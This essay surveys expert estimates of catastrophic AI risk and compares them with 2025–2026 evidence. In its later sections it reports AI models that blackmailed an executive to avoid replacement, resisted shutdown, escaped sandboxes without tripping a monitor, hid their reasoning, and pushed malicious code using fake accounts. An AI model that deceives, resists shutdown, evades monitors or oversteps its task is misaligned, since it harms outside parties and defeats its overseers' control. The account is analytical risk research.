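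A much smaller test came in the summer of 2026, when AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that both companies paused some training to investigate. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. The companies responded more than Soares's pessimism would suggest, but less than they would need to for Carlsmith's hopes to be met.

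Christiano is also more hopeful about using AI to help with alignment. He expects systems that can suggest ideas, find flaws in them and propose repairs well before any system can double the pace of AI research. By the time a system can double that pace, it should also greatly speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky doubts that people could check an AI's proposals, but Christiano replies that checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field.

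This is probably true of a proof or a piece of engineering that people can test, but less clearly true of advice on how to control a superintelligence, when the AI giving the advice may benefit if it fails. Christiano agrees that AI help doesn't eliminate the problem. He argues that AI would speed up safety research as well as the research that makes AI dangerous, so safety research wouldn't necessarily fall behind if AI improved rapidly.

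### Takeover without extinction

In 2023 Christiano gave separate probabilities for several outcomes that people tend to lump together as "doom". *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets them out. In these estimates, "powerful AI" means AI good enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build, 7% from smarter systems that those systems build |
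| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of an AI takeover, 9% from other causes, such as more destructive wars |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from an AI takeover, 9% from the other deaths, 15% in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia |

Christiano's p(doom) could be 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on the question. A newspaper could present him as fairly relaxed or close to despair by choosing which figure to quote. More than half of the 46% doesn't involve an AI takeover.

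Christiano thinks there is about an even chance that a takeover would leave most people alive, at least for the first ten years, mainly because he finds it plausible that AI systems would care about humans a little. Keeping people alive would take very little of a civilisation's vast resources, so slight concern may be enough for that, though it wouldn't be enough to give humans back control.

Even these categories leave out some possibilities, such as an outcome that isn't good but doesn't irreversibly ruin the future. One commenter on the graphs imagines an immortal dictator who uses AI to rule for a thousand years before humanity gets another chance at a good future.

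### The estimates of 2026

These estimates reached a mass audience through the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in September 2026. He said that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that staff at Anthropic understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

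Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, quotes Coxon's warning that AI systems would soon "acquire real power and resources". Coxon gave no probability. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he complained that the companies' safety work couldn't withstand the pressure to compete, not that it was fake. He also objected to private companies deciding on their own to build such systems. He left the industry and urged other researchers to think about whether to keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

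Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of over 10% within the next decade in a reply to Coxon. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company wasn't clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that the company's more senior employees were more worried. He said researchers could only "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

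Hubinger was giving a personal estimate, not Anthropic's. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, adds that Hubinger considers the current risk low, and presents the 10% as the risk "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's own sentence doesn't include that condition. An unconditional 10% already allows for the chance that safeguards will work, so the risk without them would be higher.

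Carlsmith's revised figure was also over 10%, but for the period up to 2070. Hubinger expects a similar risk within ten years.

In November 2026 Buck Shlegeris gave an even shorter deadline, in response to a forecast by the AI Futures Project that AI would match the researchers at AI companies sometime in 2027. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes him as seeing a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI will prevent you from living normally within a year, whether because you are dead or enslaved or because there is a major war or a release of biological weapons. This is a much broader event than extinction, so the 20% doesn't mean that Shlegeris is twice as pessimistic as Hubinger. It is still surprisingly high for someone who criticised Yudkowsky and Soares for overconfidence.

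Scott Alexander put the chance of catastrophe below 25% when he reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares' book, and now puts it between one in five and one in three. Elon Musk has put it at around 20%, according to Axios. None of these people thinks catastrophe is nearly certain, but several of them now expect the danger within years.

Wennerberg finds the calm tone of such statements strange. He writes that most people who believed in a 10% to 50% chance of extinction next year would be out of their minds with fear, whereas AI safety researchers publish carefully worded posts and charts. He doesn't doubt their sincerity, but thinks their manner makes them hard to believe.

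### A halt, a slowdown or safeguards

MIRI wants a worldwide halt, but many people with moderate estimates prefer a slowdown. The AI Futures Project has described both. Under its Plan S, the world stops developing more advanced AI. Under Plan A, developers slow down and build superintelligence only around 2040, when they are confident about alignment. According to Wennerberg, the group favours Plan A and calls a shutdown unrealistic. Wennerberg suspects that its members also find a future without superintelligence a little dull.

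Some people inside the companies want a slowdown too. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that it was risky to race towards AI that builds improved versions of itself. Nolan reports that Pachocki favours both voluntary steps by the companies and binding rules that might make all of them slow down.

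The companies' current approach is to keep building and improve the safeguards as they go. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic deny that safety and ability inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. But when those models go wrong, the consequences can be worse. Both companies hope that stronger AI will work out how to make its successors safe. Christiano's argument about AI help partly supports this hope, but Hubinger's remark shows that the companies haven't yet turned it into a plan.

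The choice between these policies depends less on how large the risk is than on how much each policy would reduce it. Suppose one person puts the risk at 95% and thinks five more years of research would lower it only to 94%. Another puts it at 20% and thinks they would lower it to 10%. The less worried person expects a five-year delay to reduce the risk ten times as much. This helps explain why MIRI asks for a halt that could last for generations, while someone with a moderate estimate may be content with a shorter slowdown to allow time for research.

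It also shows why a 10% estimate can justify drastic action. By Gowers's method, cutting the probability of extinction from 10% to 5% would save over 400 million lives in expectation. Christiano considers the same reduction in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* and guesses that one more person working on the problem could easily achieve a thousandth of it. That would lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 20,000, which he calls "a good deal".

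These sums don't show that any particular measure would work. A halt that one country evades could deprive everyone else of the benefits of AI without reducing the risk much. Christiano calls "don't build powerful AI" a difficult policy problem because it needs a kind of international cooperation that has often failed even when the stakes were clear. Still, in 2022 he thought the chance of governments restricting powerful computers was much higher than the chance Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving.

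Moderate estimates also tend to assume that people will try to reduce the risk. Christiano's 22% for an AI takeover assumes realistic attempts to prevent one. With no policy effort at all, he would put it at perhaps 50%, so the 22% can't be used to argue that no effort is needed.

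## What surveys say about who expects catastrophe

Most people whose p(doom) gets into the news have spent years thinking about AI risk, but surveys also reach researchers who haven't. In the best-known series of surveys, the typical AI researcher puts the chance of human extinction or something comparable at about 5%. That is far below MIRI's 90% but well above the negligible risk that many sceptics see.

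### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals and offered them $50 to answer questions about the future of AI. About 15% of those it reached, 2,778 people, took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, appeared in a journal two years later with the full results.

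For one question, all respondents had to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%. The mean was 9%, because some people gave much higher figures, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%.

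Each person also answered one of three questions about the chance of AI causing extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% for future AI advances in general, 5% for the next hundred years, and 10% for humans being unable to control advanced AI. The 10% is inconsistent with the 5% for AI in general, because losing control is only one way for AI to cause such a catastrophe. But the two groups' answers were closer than their medians. Of those asked the general question, 47% answered 10% or more, compared with 51% of those asked about control. Because people tend to give round numbers, that small difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

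About two-thirds of these researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Respondents were less convinced that AI systems would seek power, a premise of Bostrom's and Carlsmith's arguments. The survey listed eleven traits that some of the most advanced systems might have by 2043, and the median respondent considered only one of them, taking actions to attain power, less likely than not. Even so, 54% thought Russell had identified a very important problem, or one of the most important in the field, when he warned that advanced AI may do exactly what we ask instead of what we want.

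These answers date from less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, when expectations were changing quickly. Respondents thought there was a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the previous year's respondents had estimated. But the median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2023, the same as in 2016 and 2022, so expecting AI sooner had not made the typical researcher more worried about extinction.

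AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024 and titled its summary *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. The questions are too different to measure a trend, but wanting AI to slow down is no longer unusual among researchers.

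### Loaded questions and missing respondents

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that told people to assume machines will surpass humans at everything, which some researchers doubt will ever happen.

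That assumption can't explain the 5%, though, because the three questions about extinction and disempowerment didn't include it and their medians were just as high. Half of the respondents had also answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it, complaining that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The complaint is fair, because two people who answer 5% may be imagining different disasters. Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. The survey disproves the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI worries about it.

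Other critics questioned whether the respondents were representative. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that unconcerned researchers hadn't opened the survey. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation, as she usually does with requests from strangers, and guessed that junior people were more likely to reply. She also noted that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences.

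AI Impacts has good answers to most of these objections, and its evidence shows that the headline figure doesn't come from activists flooding the survey. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so hardly anyone quit over the questions about extinction. Senior and junior researchers gave much the same estimates. Most important, people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

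If people who have barely thought about a question give the same figure as everyone else, the figure may not reflect much thought. Dietterich doubts that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". Someone who has never considered the matter may answer 5% just to say that the outcome is unlikely but that they can't rule it out.

The way a question presents probabilities can also change the answers. In an earlier study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of the odds of rare events. That is about the difference between 5% and one in 20 million. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway. Still, the 2023 survey is much better evidence that concern is widespread among researchers than that the risk is about 5%.

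### Tools or agents

The AI Impacts survey asked little about why researchers hold these views. Severin Field looked for the reasons in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field invited 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of them authors at a leading conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academics, and roughly one in ten worked on AI safety.

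Respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs won't have goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and wanted more caution.

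Over three-quarters of respondents (78% in the abstract, 77% in the results) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Respondents were more divided on whether such risks are generally overstated, with 43% agreeing, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can think that researchers should pay some attention to a danger that others exaggerate.

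Field also tested people's knowledge of the arguments. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the rest knew a little. People who knew more about it were less likely to think that others overstate the risks. Similarly, only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought we could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

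Field suggests that some people are sceptical because they don't know the research. That is probably true of some, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim of exaggeration was 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The influence could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety.

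Field's own experiment gives another reason for doubt. Participants read one of four short texts, including a passage by Russell and an article that didn't mention existential risk, and then rated the same statements again. Their opinions barely changed, and the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. If ignorance were the main obstacle, Russell's summary should have changed their opinions more, though people can learn only so much from a short passage.

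### The people who worry most

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed attendees before the event, describing them as leaders and key thinkers on existential risk and AI safety. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The mean was 34%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

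Nine of the 59, or 15%, put the probability at 70% or above. So even among people who had chosen to work on these dangers, most did not expect a catastrophe. The near-certainty view is only about what happens if someone builds superintelligence, so the 15% isn't the exact share who hold it.

Attendees also understood the question differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, though one that might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if it had no humans like those alive today.

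The organisers acknowledged that their sample favoured people who already thought the risks deserved attention. One commenter pointed out that researchers who expect AGI to be far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders, and that AI ethicists were unlikely to attend. Others thought the guest list favoured one social and intellectual circle, and named MIRI, campaigners for a pause and academic machine learning as outside it. If so, the summit may have had too few people at both extremes of opinion.

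A more specific criticism concerned the attendees' priorities. Nearly three-quarters wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, attendees slightly favoured spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. One commenter noted that several widely read memos for the summit had promoted the first cause. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and had long held views on such questions.

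### Why the figures don't line up

These medians come from questions about different things, so they don't show that safety leaders think the risk is five times as high as ordinary AI researchers do. The table also includes results from a 2022 forecasting tournament, whose participants included "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

| Respondents | Event | Cause | Deadline | Median |
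|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | machines that surpass humans at every task, assumed to exist | none | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | people unable to control AI | none | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | AI advances | 100 years | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | extinction | AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
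| AI experts, 2022 | extinction | AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Existential risk experts, 2022 | extinction | AI | 2100 | 4.75% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment | anything | 2100 | 25% |

The summit's question didn't mention AI, so its 25% isn't strictly a p(doom). An attendee who feared a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would have included those. The question also counted disempowerment, which the tournament's question left out. Someone who thinks AI will probably take control but spare us could answer 2% to the tournament's question and 60% to the summit's.

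The figures also depend on the assumptions behind them. Carlsmith's 5%, for example, rises to about 8% if you assume that someone can build the systems in question. In the table, only the question about an extremely bad outcome included such an assumption.

The tournament gives the clearest evidence that forecasts depend on who makes them. All its participants forecast the same event by the same date, yet the existential risk experts' median was more than twelve times the superforecasters'. This doesn't show which group is right. The experts know more about the subject, but may have chosen it because they were already worried. The superforecasters have a better record on questions that are settled within a few years, but that may not help much in forecasting an unprecedented danger decades away.

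### What the two sides disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines where people's reasoning about AI risk diverges, which percentages can't show. It draws on almost eight years of interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. The researchers used three language models to extract guests' conclusions about AI's risks and the premises behind each conclusion. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

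The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk: 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, and kept the pairs whose conclusions contradicted each other. They then searched for the root disagreements, which the two speakers couldn't resolve by settling some other point.

About 40% of the root disagreements were about what causes what, and 26% were about what will happen. Another 19% were about present or past facts. Only 11% were about values, such as which outcomes are desirable, and most of the remainder were about definitions.

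LeCun, for example, expects personal AI assistants to block manipulation by hostile AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and notes that new technologies have always prompted countermeasures. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more, with no second chance after a fatal mistake. Both think extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether we could recover from a serious failure. MIRI and its more moderate critics disagree about much the same questions.

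The method can detect disagreements about values where they are common. When guests discussed AI companions, values accounted for about a third of the disagreements, because people disputed whether a relationship with a machine can be as good as one with a person. But podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and the study covers only the reasons they gave and the unstated premises that the models inferred. Someone might argue about forecasts in public but be moved mainly by a love of technology or a distrust of the companies.

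The Forecasting Research Institute had already tested whether long discussions would reveal hidden conflicts of values. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Koçak and colleagues point out that the institute also traced the disagreement mainly to forecasts and beliefs about causes, even though months of debate could have revealed that the participants wanted different things.

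Neither group moved much towards the other, even though evidence can settle a disagreement about forecasts more easily than one about values. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. The sceptics put the chance that AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result. These outcomes are broader than an existential catastrophe, so the sceptics' 30% is not an estimate of the chance of extinction alone. But many of them evidently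 thought AI could do enormous harm, and mainly doubted that it would do so this century.

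## How the predictions compare with the AI systems of 2025 and 2026

Nobody can test the main claims about superintelligence, because nobody has built one. But the older arguments also imply that weaker AI systems should begin to speed up AI research, behave better when they think someone is watching, seek access that nobody gave them, and resist shutdown. Many readers of Bostrom's stories also expected AI to follow instructions so literally that the results would be disastrous. AI companies and outside testers published evidence on all of these predictions in 2025 and 2026.

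### How much AI speeds up AI research

Good and Bostrom expected AI systems to take over the work of improving AI. OpenAI tracks this by estimating how often AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, succeed at tasks from its researchers. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the success rate without human help at 46% in October, up from 23% in March, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over those months.

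Agents can finish more tasks without making research much faster. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, according to the September edition of *Research acceleration*. But very little of their output was high-level planning, and people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed. In interviews for the November edition, researchers complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

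METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the overall pace of progress at Anthropic by spending 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration.

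The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders can't check that evidence.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company's public position shifted a little in late November, when Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

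Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's accounts of themselves could both be right. If writing code takes 30% of a research project's time and AI makes it instant, the other 70% remains, so the project finishes only about 1.4 times as fast. A company whose experiments are mostly held up by waits for computers would gain even less.

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks internal data from OpenAI and Google refutes the most dramatic forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmarks with real work by the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours for the best models in September, while the figure from real work at OpenAI is about 12 minutes, or 133 times shorter. Agents can still finish nearly half of tasks more than ten times that long, because a system can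 succeed at many long tasks and yet fail too often at short ones to reach 80%. Naam has little data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures.

People close to the near-certainty view see the start of the intelligence explosion that MIRI warns about. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, and he expects it to go "quite poorly" if it comes that fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is closer to the moderate-risk view. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

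If AI did most of the research work and progress stayed at its old pace, that would count heavily against an intelligence explosion. DeepMind's October report came fairly close to this. METR's result surprised people in the other direction. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If several companies sustained a doubling, sceptics would find it hard to explain away. So far only one company has had a doubling, and even that can't show whether the pace will keep rising or level off, a question Bostrom's equation leaves open.

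### Behaviour under observation

An AI that planned a treacherous turn would have to recognise when people were testing it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered whether it might be in an alignment test (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would have anyway, so suspicion alone doesn't show deception. But if a model voices this suspicion in 960 of 1,000 test runs, only 40 runs are left that could show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and it may have had the same suspicion in some of those without mentioning it.

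A 2025 experiment by Anthropic, *Agentic Misalignment*, gives more direct evidence. Researchers placed Claude Opus 4 in an invented company, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he had a secret it could use against him. The model blackmailed him in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. The researchers didn't control what the model believed, so its stated belief might not have caused the difference, but the gap is large and in the direction that Bostrom's argument predicts.

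AISI's December findings were mostly about what models can do when told to. One concerns reasoning that a model doesn't write down, so people can't read it. GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

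In another test, AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions. In the least protected version, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These percentages exclude refusals, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs even though its safeguards were off. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening faster than they anticipated.

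This evidence tells us more about what models can do than what they are inclined to do. Someone with moderate views can treat it as bad news about a tool they were relying on to spot clumsy deception early. A sceptic can reply that the models hid things only because researchers asked them to, and that a system trained on internet text, which includes plenty about AI tests, will naturally mention them.

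People with bleaker views are not reassured by good behaviour in tests. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, argues that a model as capable as Mythos was almost bound to look aligned, which is "very distinct" from being aligned. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on that model's safety report, also rejects drawing any conclusion about alignment from scores on everyday tasks.

They are right about the logic, but as with Bostrom's argument, it means that good behaviour can't count against their view. A fairer test would compare a model's behaviour under obvious supervision with its behaviour in a situation it can't distinguish from real work. This is why UK AISI has built a tool to simulate realistic working conditions. If capable models behaved equally well in both situations, and researchers could confirm from the models' internal workings that they didn't suspect a test, the case for a treacherous turn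 would be much weaker. The sceptics' position would be hard to defend if models in ordinary use, with no instruction to hide anything, behaved worse whenever they thought nobody was watching.

### Reaching for access and resisting shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple maths problems and a warning that their computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reran the test and found that the resistance disappeared once they clearly specified in the instructions that shutdown took priority over the maths.

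This suggests that o3 was trying to finish its task and misjudged which instruction mattered more. That is reassuring, because o3 stopped resisting when people made clear what they wanted. Its resistance also fits Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence, since a few unfinished maths problems were enough reason for it to resist.

The incidents of summer 2026 were more serious because they affected real organisations. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on the latest models it planned to release.

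Eight days later, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of its own test systems. AISI had been testing models' hacking skills by having them retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had deliberately given them internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the simulation and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

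The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs of the challenge by several models and counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI accepted some of the blame because its choices, including switching off the developers' safeguards against hacking, had partly made the behaviour possible. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI was able to resume most of its work by 1 October.

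Mythos 5 had to find a piece of data, and other people's software looked like a way to get it. This too is instrumental convergence on a small scale, though nothing in these accounts suggests that Mythos 5 was trying to survive or gain lasting power. The plan was also bad, and a machine with the foresight Bostrom imagines would probably have expected to be caught.

The incident is even further from a treacherous turn. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in simulated repeats of the test, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. A scheming AI behaves well in tests and badly in the world, whereas Mythos 5 did harmful things while reasoning that it was in a test. This made the problem visible while it was still fairly easy to investigate.

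Anthropic's later figures suggest that developers can reduce this behaviour. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Mythos 5 had used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed in October about whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

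Low rates also add up when companies run agents constantly. If an agent had an independent 3.1% chance of overstepping on each task, it would have about a 96% chance of overstepping at least once in 100 tasks. The real rate should be much lower, because Anthropic designed these scenarios to make overstepping easy.

The fall from 39% to 3.1% roughly fits the moderate-risk view, in which developers find and reduce faults while systems are too weak to do lasting damage. But the increase in voiced suspicion makes it harder to dismiss MIRI's worry that such training favours systems that hide their faults. The near-certainty view would be weaker if the rate kept falling in both tests and ordinary use as models became more capable, without a rise in suspicion.

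Sceptics have reason to point to the artificial conditions, since AISI asked the model to hack something and removed its safeguards. But nobody asked it to attack outsiders, so the incident counts against the idea that an AI will stay within its task unless a person directs it elsewhere. After studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge. Such a deployment is a long way from taking over the world, but sceptics who think AI systems can't have these motives at all need another explanation for the evidence.

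### Understanding what people want

Bostrom's example of an AI that is told to make people smile and paralyses their faces into grins now looks dated. A modern chatbot given the same request suggests jokes or a kind note, and it can explain why paralysing people's faces would be a terrible idea. Critics of the older arguments regard the example as a failed prediction. Defenders say that nobody predicted AI would misunderstand human values, because the worry was always that it would understand them and not adopt them.

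The critics' best evidence comes from Yudkowsky's early writing. In the 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky warned that a system trained on examples may not learn the concept its makers have in mind. A system trained to value smiling people, for instance, might fill space with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Yudkowsky also treated it as naive to think that a neural network could learn chess from sequences of winning and losing moves. AlphaZero later learned chess in roughly that way, by playing against itself. Someone who read the essay in 2008 could reasonably have concluded that human values would be extremely hard for machines to learn.

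Katja Grace developed this objection in 2022 by comparing values to faces. You could call human faces "fragile" in the way Yudkowsky called values fragile, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet AI systems that learn to generate faces don't leave out the nose. If machines can learn something that complicated from examples, perhaps they can learn our values too.

Nate Soares replied that producing a typical face is the wrong test. A superintelligence would search for whatever scored highest by its own standard, and the image that a system rates as most face-like may not look human. Similarly, a system might recognise ordinary good outcomes but still have a standard of value that goes wrong when pushed to an extreme. One answer is that modern image generators don't search for the most face-like image, so there is no reason to assume that future AI will treat values that way. Soares's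 objection is stronger for agents that companies train to get the highest score they can.

Bostrom wrote outright in his 2014 book that the AI may know what we meant, so the historical criticism does not apply to him. Yudkowsky's case is more mixed, because his smiling-faces example can be read as describing either a system that never learns the right concept or one that learns it and pursues something else. Defenders say they have been explaining the second reading for at least a decade.

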